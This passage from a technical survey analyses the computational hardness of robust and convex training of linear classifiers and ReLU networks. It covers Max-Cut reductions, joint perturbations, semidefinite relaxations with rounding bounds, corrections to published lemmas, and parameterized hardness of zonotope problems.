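The labels are only notation in the linear dual, since negating half of the examples and relabeling them −1 leaves the program unchanged. A more serious objection is that no linear classifier separates these data. The rows of an incidence matrix sum to zero, so no w can give all of them positive scores, nor can it give positive scores to both v_i and −v_i. A hardness result for data on which ordinary linear training is impossible would have little bearing on linear training.

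We can make the data separable by appending a small positive number κ to every row. The vector w = (0, …, 0, 1/κ) then gives every row a score of 1. For an incidence matrix, the appended coordinate increases F(1, …, 1)² by at most κ²n², where n is the number of vertices. With κ = 0.1/n, the increase is at most 0.01, so we can still recover M(G). Rescaling a row by 1/c_v keeps its last coordinate positive, so every dataset in the ellipsoid search remains separable. The worst-case dual is therefore hard even on data for which ordinary max-margin training is an easy convex program.

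For a ReLU network, negating an example can change the problem, so we instead take two copies of the hard dataset in separate sets of coordinates and label one copy +1 and the other −1. Every positive example is then orthogonal to every negative one. Wang and Pilanci show in Proposition 3 that, when no positive example has a positive inner product with a negative one, the dual constraint splits into one constraint for each class. The optimal value is therefore 2D, where D is the optimal value for one copy. If an algorithm returns multipliers that total at least (1 − ε)2D, the multipliers for at least one class total at least (1 − ε)D, and they solve the one-label problem with the same relative error.

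The balanced construction still works if the network has an unpenalized output intercept, which would make the one-label version trivial. When every label is +1, the intercept alone can set every output to 1 and satisfy all the margin constraints. In the dual, the intercept adds the condition that the multipliers of the two classes have equal sums. With two copies, using the same optimal multipliers for both classes satisfies this condition, so the value is still 2D and the dual is as hard as before.

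## Checking whether one perturbation acts on many examples

A joint perturbation is one bounded choice by the adversary that moves many examples at once. If a camera's gain drifts, every photograph it takes becomes brighter or darker by the same factor. If a preprocessing script subtracts the wrong average from a feature, that feature shifts by the same amount in every example. Imprecise weights have a similar effect, because a relative error in a linear classifier's weight w_j is equivalent to multiplying feature j by the same factor in every example. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski point out more generally in *Robust Optimization* that implementing a solution with a relative error in each variable is equivalent to implementing it exactly with errors in the data.

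In all these cases the perturbed example is x_i + B_i s, where the vector s is the shared error and the known matrix B_i describes how s affects example i. For the camera, s is a single number and B_i is x_i itself.

### Hard margins stay easy

Robust max-margin training requires y_i w·(x_i + B_i s) ≥ 1 for every example and every allowed s. Each example has its own constraint, which must survive its own worst s, so it makes no difference whether the same s is also the worst one for another example. If s ranges over a cube of radius r, the constraints are

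y_i w·x_i − r‖B_i'w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i,

which a linear program can represent. The answer is the same as if every example had a separate copy of s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, study constraints of this type, which must hold whatever the data turn out to be, and show that an ellipsoidal uncertainty set leads to a conic quadratic program.

Sharing one perturbation across examples does affect the dual. Suppose two examples labelled +1 are at (1 − s, 0) and (0, 1 + s), with s between −1/2 and 1/2. A learner who moves first needs both weights to be 2, so the weight vector has length 2.828. An adversary who moves first can force a length of at most 2.108, by choosing s = 1/2 or s = −1/2. The value of the best-case dual with a shared s is therefore 2.108, which is less than the robust training value of 2.828. Beck and Ben-Tal's theorem does not cover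 this case because s appears in two constraints. Giving each example its own copy of s in the dual makes the two values equal again.

### A sum of losses can be hard

With the hinge loss, the problem becomes

minimise over w: max over s of Σ_i max{0, 1 − y_i w·(x_i + B_i s)}.

Now the same s appears in every term, and a choice that raises the loss on one example may lower it on another. Because the sum is convex in s, it reaches its maximum over a cube at some corner, but the adversary has to find that corner.

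It is easy to turn this problem into a different one by accident. If the learner chooses the hinge loss's error variables ξ_i before s is known, and the constraint on each ξ_i must hold for all s, then each ξ_i must again cover the worst s for its own example. This is the easy problem with separate perturbations, and its value is only an upper bound on the value of the joint problem.

### The reduction from Max-Cut

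The reduction below and its extensions do not come from the literature. Let G be a graph with at least one edge. Each vertex i has a shared error s_i in [−1, 1], which we can think of as the calibration error of a sensor. For each edge {i, j} there are two scalar examples labelled +1, at

1 − (s_i − s_j) and 1 − (s_j − s_i).

Each example depends on the difference between two sensors' errors. We add |E| fixed examples at 1, also labelled +1. The classifier has a single weight w.

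At w = 1, the fixed examples have zero loss. The two examples for an edge have losses max{0, s_i − s_j} and max{0, s_j − s_i}, which sum to |s_i − s_j|. The adversary therefore maximises Σ |s_i − s_j| over the cube. At a corner, each cut edge contributes 2 and each uncut edge contributes 0, so the worst-case loss is 2M(G).

No other w does better:

- If w ≥ 1, let s be the largest cut. Each cut edge has examples at −1 and 3, and the first has loss 1 + w. The total is at least M(G)(1 + w), which is at least 2M(G).
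- If 1/3 ≤ w ≤ 1, use the same s. A cut edge has loss 1 + w, an uncut edge has loss 2(1 − w), and each fixed example has loss 1 − w. The total is 2M(G) + 3(|E| − M(G))(1 − w), which is at least 2M(G).
- If w ≤ 1/3, let s = 0. All 3|E| examples are then at 1, and their total loss is 3|E|(1 − w) ≥ 2|E| ≥ 2M(G).

The smallest worst-case loss is therefore 2M(G), so computing it is NP-hard. The objective is a convex function of one variable, and it is hard to minimise only because we cannot evaluate it efficiently.

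The fixed examples are necessary. Without them, a graph with one edge would have a worst-case loss of 4/3 at w = 1/3, less than the 2 we need.

For the triangle, there are nine examples and the smallest worst-case loss is 4, at w = 1. If each of the six edge examples could instead move separately by up to 2, each would have a worst-case loss of 1 + w for w ≥ 0. The total for w between 0 and 1 would be 6(1 + w) + 3(1 − w) = 9 + 3w, so the minimum would be 9, at w = 0. For any graph, the same calculation gives 3|E|, which is easy to compute and does not depend on the size of the largest cut.

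Approximating the value is also hard. An estimate of 2M(G) within a factor of 1 + ε gives an estimate of M(G) within the same factor, and Håstad showed that approximating Max-Cut this closely is NP-hard for every ε below 1/16.

The hardness does not require large perturbations either. Suppose the edge examples are at 1 ± r(s_i − s_j) for some r between 0 and 1/2, and there are another |E| fixed examples at −1 with label +1. These fixed examples are always misclassified when w is positive, and they stop the learner from offsetting the perturbations by increasing w. A similar case analysis gives an optimum of 2rM(G) + 2|E|, again at w = 1.

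### Finding the classifier is also hard

One could object that w = 1 is optimal for every graph, so an algorithm can return the best classifier without knowing its loss. Different fixed examples make the classifier itself hard to find. Keep the original edge examples, but use k fixed examples at 1 and q at −1, all labelled +1. Let

τ = (2|E| + k − q)/3,

and choose k and q so that τ is positive. Between w = 1/3 and w = 1, the worst-case loss changes linearly from 2τ + 2q to 2M(G) + 2q. It decreases before w = 1/3 and increases after w = 1. The best w is therefore 1/3 if M(G) > τ and 1 if M(G) < τ.

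To decide whether G has a cut of at least c edges, we set τ = c − 1/3 and look at the w that training returns. For the triangle and c = 2, we need k = 0 and q = 1. The loss is 5.33 at w = 1/3 and 6 at w = 1, so training returns 1/3 and the answer is yes. For c = 3, we need k = 2 and q = 0. The losses are then 5.33 and 4, so training returns 1 and the answer is no.

A nearly optimal w is enough to approximate M(G). Suppose the worst-case loss of w is within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum, and consider only thresholds τ between |E|/2 and |E|, with k = 0 or q = 0. Then q is at most |E|/2, which exceeds neither τ nor M(G). If w is above 2/3, then M(G) ≤ (1 + 4ε)τ, because otherwise its loss would be too far above the loss at 1/3. If w is 2/3 or less, then τ ≤ (1 + 4ε)M(G) by a similar argument. Trying successive thresholds gives M(G) to within a factor of about (1 + 4ε)², so finding such a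 w is NP-hard for every ε below about 0.007.

With one weight and no intercept, w = 1/3 and w = 1 predict the same labels, but with a second feature the predictions can differ. We give all the examples so far a second coordinate of 0 and add two fixed examples labelled +1 at (0, −3/2) and (0, 1). The total loss on these two examples depends only on the second weight and is smallest at −2/3. A new point at (1, 1) then has score w − 2/3, which is −1/3 if G has a cut of at least c edges and 1/3 if it does not. It can therefore be NP-hard to compute even the label that the optimal classifier gives to one new point.

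### Structured robust least squares

Joint perturbations have a longer history in regression, where the learner minimises the length of the residual Aw − b. In El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, the data A and b are unknown but bounded, and the learner minimises the worst-case residual. Suppose the squares of all the errors in A and b add up to at most ρ². The worst residual then has length

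‖Aw − b‖₂ + ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1).

This follows because the errors can add a vector of length at most ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1) to the residual, in any direction, and the worst direction is that of the residual. El Ghaoui and Lebret solve the problem with a second-order cone program, which takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of A. They interpret the method as Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights.

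They also treat structured errors. For example, the entries along each diagonal of a Toeplitz matrix are equal, so one wrong measurement appears in many rows. When such a structure is known, they solve the problem in polynomial time with a semidefinite program, a convex program in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite. If the data are rational functions of the perturbation, their method minimises only an upper bound on the worst residual.

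Whether the structured problem is easy depends on the shape of the perturbation set. For fixed w, the residual is linear in the shared error s, so its squared length is a convex quadratic in s. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, explain why the problem is easy when the set is a single ellipsoid. The S-lemma, which gives conditions under which one quadratic inequality implies another, turns the requirement that the bound hold for every s in the ellipsoid into one matrix inequality with one extra unknown.

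When the perturbation set is a box, Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given solution is robust is NP-hard. For any positive definite Q, they can choose the data so that the quadratic becomes s'Qs. A box is an intersection of ellipsoids if we allow infinitely long ones, so the check is also hard for intersections of ellipsoids in general. For two ellipsoids, however, *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) reports that a semidefinite program solves robust least squares under suitable regularity conditions.

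The worst-case hinge loss is still hard to compute when the shared perturbation s is limited to the ball ‖s‖₂ ≤ 1. Let v_1, …, v_n be any vectors, and for each i let there be two examples labelled +1, at 1 − v_i·s and 1 + v_i·s, with the same s for every i. At w = 1 the worst-case loss is the maximum of Σ_i |v_i·s| over s. This equals P, the length of the longest signed sum of the v_i, which Briët and colleagues proved hard to approximate.

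To make w = 1 optimal, we scale the vectors so that their squared lengths add up to between n² and 4n², and add 2n² fixed examples at 1. The scaling keeps P between n and 2n². The lower bound holds because the squared length of a signed sum averages at least n² over random signs. We then fix the s that is worst at w = 1. For w ≥ 1, the loss is at least P + (w − 1)(P − n), and for w between 0 and 1, it is at least wP + 2n²(1 − w). Both are at least P because n ≤ P ≤ 2n². For negative w, the fixed examples alone contribute a loss of more than 2n². The optimum is therefore P, and estimating it is NP-hard for every ε below √(π/2) − 1, or about 0.253.

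### A total budget turns robustness into regularisation

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, study a joint set that keeps the hinge loss easy. The adversary may move every example, but the sizes of all the moves must satisfy Σ_i ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c. If no linear classifier separates the data, the worst-case loss is

c‖w‖∗ + Σ_i max{0, 1 − y_i w·x_i}.

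This is the objective of an ordinary regularised support vector machine. With an ℓ2 budget the penalty is c‖w‖₂, and the more common squared penalty gives an equivalent problem for a suitable trade-off parameter.

Moving an example by δ_i raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖∗‖δ_i‖, so the whole budget c raises the total loss by at most c‖w‖∗. Because the data are not separable, every w gives some example a negative score. That example's hinge loss rises linearly as its score falls, so the adversary attains the bound by using the whole budget on that example.

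If the data are separable, some w gives every example a score above 1. Against such a w, the adversary must use part of the budget before causing any loss, so the formula is only an upper bound. Training is still easy because the loss is convex in the moves, and any allowed set of moves is a weighted average of moves that use the whole budget on one example. One of these n single-example attacks is therefore worst, and an algorithm can compare them all.

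Xu and colleagues contrast this total budget with separate perturbations of each example. The smallest set of separate perturbations that includes everything the budget allows lets each of the n examples move by up to c, for a total movement of up to nc. The penalty can then be n times as large, which they call overly conservative. Suppose two examples labelled +1 are at 0.5 and −0.5 and w = 1. Their hinge losses are 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2. A total budget of 1 can raise the sum to 3, while separate moves of up to 1 can raise it to 4.

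The equivalence also gives a way to choose the penalty. If c is uncertain but has a known distribution, a learner minimising the expected worst-case loss should use the mean of c as the coefficient. Xu and colleagues also use the result to explain why regularised classifiers generalise. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and show that, as both sets grow, almost every test example can be paired with a nearby training example that has the same label. The penalty then accounts for the small differences within the pairs.

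The triangle's nine examples, all at 1 before any perturbation, show how much the adversary's set matters:

| What the adversary may do | Smallest worst-case loss | Best w | Computation for general graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a total budget of 2 | 2 | 1 | Easy |
| Choose one shared s | 4 | 1 | NP-hard |
| Move each edge example by up to 2 | 9 | 0 | Easy |

### Which joint sets are easy

Sharing one perturbation across all examples does not by itself make training hard. Suppose the adversary adds the same vector δ, with norm at most r, to every example, as happens when preprocessing subtracts the wrong average. The loss depends on δ only through w·δ, which lies between −r‖w‖∗ and r‖w‖∗. The loss is convex in w·δ, so the adversary only needs to compare the two endpoints. More generally, if the shared error has k coordinates and ranges over a cube, the adversary only needs to check the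 cube's 2^k corners. With one coordinate for each of ten sensors, there are 1,024 corners, and for fixed k the number does not grow with the data.

Hardness also depends on how the examples share perturbations. *Optimization problems in graphs with locational uncertainty* (Bougeret, Omer and Poss, 2021) studies networks whose vertices have uncertain positions, which an adversary chooses to maximise the total length of the selected edges. When each vertex can be at 0 or 1, this is exactly Max-Cut. If no two edges share an endpoint, the adversary can easily maximise each edge's length separately. If the edges form a tree, the adversary can work from the leaves to the root, recording the largest total below each vertex for each of its possible positions. The paper extends this method to graphs of bounded treewidth, a measure of how close a graph is to a tree.

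The same method evaluates the worst-case hinge loss when each example depends on at most two shared errors and the pairs form a tree. Since the loss is convex in w, evaluating it efficiently is enough to train efficiently. For discrete decisions, efficient evaluation may not be enough to optimize efficiently. Bougeret and colleagues prove that finding the shortest path with uncertain positions is NP-hard even on a line, although the worst case for any given path is easy to compute.

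The adversary's problem is also easy if the loss is concave in the perturbation and the perturbation set is simple and convex. For example, an adversary might reweight the examples instead of changing them, choosing weights p_i ≥ 0 with Σ_i p_i = 1 to maximise Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w), where ℓ_i(w) is the loss of example i. The same p affects every term, but the sum is linear in p, so the adversary can maximise it by putting all the weight on the example with the largest loss.

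For a linear classifier with a convex loss, these considerations give a short test:

1. Is the worst case taken separately for each constraint, or once over a sum? If each constraint has its own worst case, training is easy whenever one can maximise a linear function over the perturbation set.
2. If it is taken over a sum, is the sum concave in the perturbation, and is the perturbation set convex and simple? If so, finding the worst case is a convex program, and training is easy.
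3. If the sum is not concave, does the set have a structure that limits the search, such as a total budget, a few shared numbers, a tree of dependencies, or an ellipsoid combined with squared loss? If none of these applies, try to encode an arbitrary graph in the examples. Failing the first two questions does not prove that the problem is hard.

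## Computing approximate solutions and recognising easy data

Although the reweighting program is NP-hard, a convex relaxation finds multipliers whose objective value is at least 79.8% of the optimum. The hard step is checking the constraint F(λ) ≤ 1, where F(λ) is the largest length of X'diag(λ)z over z in [0, 1]^n. Wang and Pilanci replace F with a slightly larger function that a standard solver can compute. For some data, one can compute F exactly, and one can recognise such data by the signs of the inner products or by the dimension of the data.

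### Relaxing the constraint

Let v_i = λ_i y_i x_i, so that X'diag(λ)z = Σ_i z_i v_i. The worst z is a corner of the cube, which keeps some examples and removes the others. To describe it with signs, take s_0, s_1, …, s_n in {−1, 1} and set z_i = (1 + s_0 s_i)/2, which keeps example i exactly when s_i = s_0. With v_0 = v_1 + … + v_n, this gives

F(λ)² = ¼ max over signs of ‖s_0 v_0 + s_1 v_1 + … + s_n v_n‖₂².

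Expanding the square gives a sum of terms s_i s_j (v_i·v_j). The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign s_i by a unit vector g_i, and each product s_i s_j by g_i·g_j:

R(λ)² = ¼ max over unit vectors of Σ_{i,j} (g_i·g_j)(v_i·v_j).

Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so R(λ) is at least F(λ). The matrix Z with entries g_i·g_j is positive semidefinite and has ones on its diagonal, and every matrix with these two properties can be written this way for some unit vectors g_i. The objective is linear in Z, so R(λ) can be computed by solving a semidefinite program.

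### The rounding bound

To turn the best unit vectors back into signs, draw a vector p with independent standard normal coordinates and let s_i be the sign of p·g_i. The signs s_i and s_j differ when the plane perpendicular to p separates g_i from g_j. If the angle between them is θ, this happens with probability θ/π, so the average of s_i s_j is

1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) arcsin(g_i·g_j).

The power series arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + … has no negative coefficients. By the Schur product theorem, multiplying two positive semidefinite matrices entry by entry gives another one. The matrix with entries arcsin(Z_ij) − Z_ij is therefore positive semidefinite. The matrix of inner products v_i·v_j is too, and the entrywise products of two such matrices always have a non-negative sum. Replacing arcsin(Z_ij) by Z_ij therefore cannot increase the total, and the average of ¼‖Σ_i s_i v_i‖₂² is at least (2/π)R(λ)².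 Some choice of signs does at least as well as the average, so

√(2/π) R(λ) ≤ F(λ) ≤ R(λ).

This is Lemma 3 of Wang and Pilanci. As printed, the lemma allows any Z with a unit diagonal, but the proof requires the Z that attains R(λ). For example, if Z is the identity, the signs are independent coin flips, and for n copies of one unit vector the average squared length of the signed sum is n, while the maximum is n². The printed arcsine series also has 1/3 where it should have 1/6, but the proof only uses that the coefficient is positive.

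### What the dual and the primal lose

The relaxed dual maximises Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0 subject to R(λ) ≤ 1. Let D be the optimal value of the reweighting program and D_R that of the relaxed dual. Every λ that satisfies the relaxed constraint also satisfies the original one, because F(λ) ≤ R(λ), so D_R ≤ D. If λ* is optimal for the reweighting program, then R(λ*) ≤ √(π/2), and √(2/π)λ* satisfies the relaxed constraint. Therefore

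0.798 D ≤ D_R ≤ D.

The primal of the reweighting program also has value D, the smallest total length of the learner's weight vectors. Multiplying D_R by √(π/2) gives an upper bound on this length that is at most 1.253 D.

With the hinge loss, each multiplier has an upper limit, but the argument still works because √(2/π)λ* is within the limits whenever λ* is. A general loss replaces Σ_i λ_i with Σ_i g(λ_i). For this case, Wang and Pilanci assume that g(aλ) ≥ C a g(λ) for every a between 0 and 1, and the guarantee is multiplied by C. If the loss is convex with infimum 0, then g is concave and g(0) = 0, so the inequality holds with C = 1. The approximation result therefore covers the logistic loss, unlike the corresponding hardness theorem.

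### Solving the relaxed dual

For fixed unit vectors, the sum in R(λ)² is the squared length of a matrix that depends linearly on λ. R is therefore a maximum of convex functions, and the relaxed dual is a convex program. Wang and Pilanci solve it with the ellipsoid method. At the centre λ_0 of the current ellipsoid they compute R(λ_0):

- If R(λ_0) ≤ 1, the point is feasible, and the method discards the half of the ellipsoid where Σ_i λ_i is smaller.
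- If R(λ_0) > 1, fix the best unit vectors and take the gradient of the resulting quadratic at λ_0. By convexity, every point on the uphill side also violates the constraint, so the method discards that half.

The number of steps grows polynomially with n and with the number of correct digits.

One can also avoid the outer loop. Let V(λ) be the matrix with rows v_0/2, …, v_n/2, which is linear in λ. By semidefinite duality, R(λ)² is the smallest Σ_i ζ_i for which diag(ζ) − V(λ)V(λ)' is positive semidefinite. The relaxed dual is then a single semidefinite program:

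maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0 and ζ, subject to Σ_i ζ_i ≤ 1 and the matrix [diag(ζ), V(λ); V(λ)', I] being positive semidefinite.

### The triangle, and how much the relaxation can lose

The three rows of the triangle's incidence matrix have length √2, and any two of them have inner product −1. By symmetry we can give every vertex the same multiplier t. The longest subset sum has length t√2, so the exact optimum is t = 1/√2 and D = 3/√2 ≈ 2.121.

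In the relaxation, v_0 is zero because the rows sum to zero. The best unit vectors for the three vertices point 120 degrees apart, which gives R² = t²(6 + 3)/4 = 9t²/4. The relaxed optimum is then t = 2/3 and D_R = 2.0. The ratio is 0.943, well above the guaranteed 0.798.

The relaxation does better here because the quadratic form counts cut edges. Rounding cuts an edge with probability θ/π, and the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation's objective. The ratio of the first quantity to the second is at least 0.87856, which is Goemans and Williamson's constant. D_R is therefore at least √0.87856 ≈ 0.937 times D for any graph whose symmetry makes all the multipliers equal.

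Other data come arbitrarily close to the bound of 0.798. If the vectors y_i x_i are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the multipliers are equal by symmetry, and the ratio D_R/D is √d times the average absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector. The ratio is 0.900 for d = 2, 0.866 for d = 3 and 0.818 for d = 10, and it tends to √(2/π) as d grows.

A better relaxation could handle the sphere, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.798 on all data unless P = NP, because the hardness limit of 2/π for positive semidefinite forms gives the same constant. A stronger guarantee has to depend on some property of the data.

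### From multipliers to a network

The relaxed dual produces multipliers but no classifier. To build one, Wang and Pilanci draw k random sign patterns from the best Z. Pattern j selects the subset A_j of examples with s_i = s_0. They then fit one linear model u_j per subset:

minimise Σ_j ‖u_j‖₂ subject to Σ_{j: i in A_j} y_i u_j·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

This is a second-order cone program. When every label is +1, its solution is a gated ReLU network whose gates switch each unit on for the examples in that unit's subset.

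The total length can be bounded using the dual of this program, which imposes the norm constraint only for the k sampled subsets. If λ satisfies these constraints, the average squared norm over the samples is at most 1. With many samples, this average is close to its expected value, which by the rounding bound is at least 2/π times the relaxed quadratic form at λ. The minimax theorem gives a Z for which this form is at least (Σ_i λ_i/D_R)² for every λ ≥ 0. Therefore Σ_i λ_i ≤ √(π/2) D_R, and the total length is at most 1.253 D, up to a small sampling error.

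The published proof uses any Z that attains R at the optimal multipliers, which is not enough. In the triangle, v_0 = 0, so g_0 has no effect on R. If we choose g_0 = −g_1, then s_1 is always the opposite of s_0, no sampled subset contains vertex 1, and the program for the u_j has no solution. If g_0 is instead perpendicular to the other three vectors, sampling selects each of the six subsets of one or two vertices with equal probability. A solver for the single semidefinite program automatically provides a suitable Z, which is the multiplier of the matrix constraint, restricted to the rows and columns of ζ and scaled to have ones on its diagonal.

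Lemma 5 of Wang and Pilanci, which controls the sampling error, also bounds the average from above, but the argument needs a bound from below. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound. Taking k proportional to (ℓD_R)⁴ log(n/δ)/ε², where ℓ is the length of the longest example, is enough to keep the additional relative error to at most ε with probability 1 − δ. This k is polynomial if the lengths of the examples differ by at most a polynomial factor.

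The gates are unnecessary when all labels are +1. Replacing a gated unit with the ordinary ReLU max{0, u_j·x_i} never lowers the scores, so the same weight vectors form an ordinary ReLU network of the same total length. For the triangle, the three single-vertex subsets give the weight vectors x_v/2, whose total length is 3/√2. This equals D, so the network is optimal even though the relaxed value was too low.

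### Signs of inner products that make the problem easy

Let K_ij = y_i y_j x_i·x_j. For given z, the squared length in the constraint is Σ_{i,j} z_i z_j λ_i λ_j K_ij. If no K_ij is negative, every term is non-negative and z = (1, …, 1) is the worst choice. No K_ij is negative when inner products are non-negative within each class and non-positive across classes, a condition that Wang and Pilanci call orthogonal separability. Under this condition, the reweighting program is the ordinary max-margin dual.

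A ReLU network is also easy to train on such data. Theorems 5 and 6 of Wang and Pilanci reduce the task to minimising ‖u_+‖₂ + ‖u_−‖₂, subject to u_+·x_i ≥ 1 for every positive example and u_−·x_i ≥ 1 for every negative one. The two vectors give a network with two hidden units, one per class. The earlier points (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−0.6, 0.8), labelled −1, satisfy the condition. The minimising vectors each have length 1, which gives the same total of 2 as before.

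The reweighting program can be solved exactly on a larger class of data, which does not appear in these papers. In this class, the examples split into two groups, with K_ij ≥ 0 within each group and K_ij ≤ 0 between them. Replacing z_i by 1 − z_i for every example in the second group gives every product of two different variables a non-negative coefficient. Maximising such a quadratic over {0, 1}^n is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method can therefore use F itself in place of R.

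For instance, images with non-negative pixel values never have negative inner products, so the two classes themselves are suitable groups. Different rows of an incidence matrix never have a positive inner product, so for graph data the two groups exist exactly when the graph is bipartite. This is consistent with Max-Cut being easy on bipartite graphs.

ReLU networks with both labels need a different condition, namely that inner products are non-positive across classes. Inner products within a class can be arbitrary. The dual then splits into one reweighting program per class, as in the two-copy construction, and Theorems 7 and 8 of Wang and Pilanci give approximation factors of 0.798 for the dual and 1.253 for the network. The best weight vectors for one class are non-negative combinations of that class's examples, so ordinary ReLU units with these weights output zero on the other class.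 In their published proof, Wang and Pilanci instead give each unit a separate gate and claim that it stays closed on the other class. This does not follow, because a gate vector can combine examples with negative coefficients.

### General data with both labels

When examples from different classes have positive inner products, the zonotopes can be long and still close together. Let H_+ and H_− be the lengths of the longest vectors in the positive and negative zonotopes at the optimal multipliers λ*. Wang and Pilanci define the geometric ratio c* = H_+/H_−. They solve a separate problem for each class, with a length limit of 1 for one class and c for the other. For c ≤ min{c*, 1/c*}, Theorem 9 guarantees a fraction (1 − c)√(2/π) of the optimum.

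The inequality on c is reversed. As printed, it would allow c to be arbitrarily close to 0, and so give a factor of almost 0.798, for every dataset. To find the correct condition, let m = min{c*, 1/c*} and suppose that H_+ is the larger length, so H_− = mH_+. The dual constraint keeps the Hausdorff distance at most 1, so H_+ − H_− ≤ 1. This gives H_+ ≤ 1/(1 − m) and H_− ≤ m/(1 − m). For (1 − c)λ* to satisfy both length limits, these bounds require c ≥ m.

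One can also drop c. If D_+ and D_− are the optimal values for the two classes alone, the split program has value D_+ + cD_−, which increases with c. Setting c = 1 is always allowed, because removing the whole other class shows that neither max-min distance exceeds the larger length. Solving both classes with the limit 1 therefore gives at least (1 − m) of the optimum, or 0.798(1 − m) with the relaxation. The algorithm does not need m to run, but it cannot determine how good its answer is, because m depends on the unknown λ*.

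When the two lengths are equal, m is 1 and the guarantee vanishes. This is not just a weakness of the proof, because solving the classes separately can give far less than the optimum. Suppose two unit vectors at an acute angle θ have opposite labels. Each multiplier can be as large as 1/sin θ, so the ReLU dual has the value 2/sin θ, while solving the classes separately gives 2. The separate solution reaches half the optimum at 30 degrees and less than 2% at 1 degree. The same data give a counterexample to the printed condition. At 30 degrees, c = 0.01 satisfies the condition, but the split program has the value 1.01, while the stated bound requires at least 3.96.

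### Exact enumeration in low dimension

The longest vector of a zonotope ends at one of its vertices, and each vertex comes from a subset {i : y_i x_i·u > 0} for some direction u. These subsets do not depend on λ, so we can list them once and solve a single cone program with one norm constraint per subset. If the data span d dimensions, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give the bound

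2 Σ_{j=0}^{d−1} C(n − 1, j)

on the number of vertices, where C(n − 1, j) is a binomial coefficient. The triangle's rows span a plane, and the formula gives its six subsets. For 100 examples it gives 200 subsets in two dimensions, 9,902 in three and about 3.8 trillion in ten. For two dimensions this is far below the 72,000 from the bound of Bai and colleagues.

For fixed d, the number of vertices grows as n^(d−1). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that enumeration finds the longest vector in time n^(d−1) times a polynomial in the input length. This is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. A fixed-parameter algorithm would run in time f(d) times a fixed power of the input length, for some function f. If a problem is W[1]-hard, no such algorithm exists unless two complexity classes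 that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

Froese and colleagues proved W[1]-hardness for several problems about ReLU networks whose output weights have both signs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana explain that those proofs rely on positive and negative units cancelling, so they left open the case of a single zonotope, the case that matters for F. Several groups settled it independently in 2026. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the longest vector of a zonotope is W[1]-hard in d. It also proves that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^{o(n)} steps), no algorithm solves the problem in time f(d)·n^{o(d)}, so enumeration is essentially optimal.

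The proofs encode the problem of finding k mutually adjacent vertices, one of each colour, or a similar search for a pattern in a graph. A centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope generated by half of its edges. If its corners lie on a circle, they are the points farthest from its centre, so maximising the length forces a choice of corner. One polygon per colour, each in its own two dimensions, therefore represents a choice of k vertices. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana attach extra coordinates to the corners, and these add the most length when the choices are consistent with the graph. Both this construction and that of Das and colleagues use a number of dimensions proportional to k, so a lower bound in terms of k becomes one in terms of d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from the pattern search, and their bound still allows an exponent of order d/log d. Das and colleagues start from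 the search for k mutually adjacent vertices, which has a stronger known lower bound, so their result rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than d.

These results concern F at one point, but they also apply to the reweighting program. The ellipsoid argument that repaired Theorem 3 recovers F(1, …, 1) from polynomially many calls to a solver for the program on rescaled rows. Rescaling does not change the dimension, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for solving the program to high precision would give one for the longest-vector problem.

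A fixed relative error is much easier to achieve in low dimension. One can choose a set of directions such that every direction lies within an angle θ of one of them, and impose the norm constraint only for their subsets. If p is the longest vector, the subset for a direction within θ of p sums to a vector of length at least ‖p‖₂ cos θ. Multiplying the solution by cos θ therefore makes it feasible, so the relative error is at most 1 − cos θ. In the plane, 23 evenly spaced directions keep the error below 1% for any number of examples. In d dimensions, the number of directions needed for relative error ε grows as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2). Das and colleagues report that Cao and others reached the same exponent in 1/ε for finding the longest vector.

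The conference version, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026), instead approximates any zonotope to within a factor of 1 + ε by one with on the order of d log d/ε² generators, however many the original has. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under the same assumption about W[1], no method can run in time f(d) times a polynomial in the input length and 1/ε.

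### Random patterns for random data

*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) uses random directions to choose the subsets, without a semidefinite program. It draws Gaussian vectors u, records which examples have u·x_i ≥ 0, and solves the convex training problem restricted to the resulting subsets. The theorem covers squared loss with weight decay and any labels. It assumes that the entries of the data matrix are independent standard normal variables and that n/d stays fixed as both grow. With high probability, the restricted optimum is then at most C√(log 2n) times the true optimum, for some constant C.

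The proof first drops the requirement that each linear model agree with its own activation pattern, and shows that random patterns lose only a constant factor in this easier problem. It then restores the requirement by writing each weight vector as a difference of two vectors that agree with the pattern, which introduces the factor √(log 2n). The number of patterns needed is proportional to the larger of log n and the number of units in an optimal network, which is at most n + 1.

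This guarantee is numerically weaker than the 1.253 guarantee and holds for random rather than worst-case data, but it requires no sign condition across classes. The experiments suggest that the method often does much better than the bound. With 300 examples in 10 dimensions, the exact convex program has about 30^10 variables, but Kim and Pilanci found that sampling around 30 patterns was enough to optimise the objective well.

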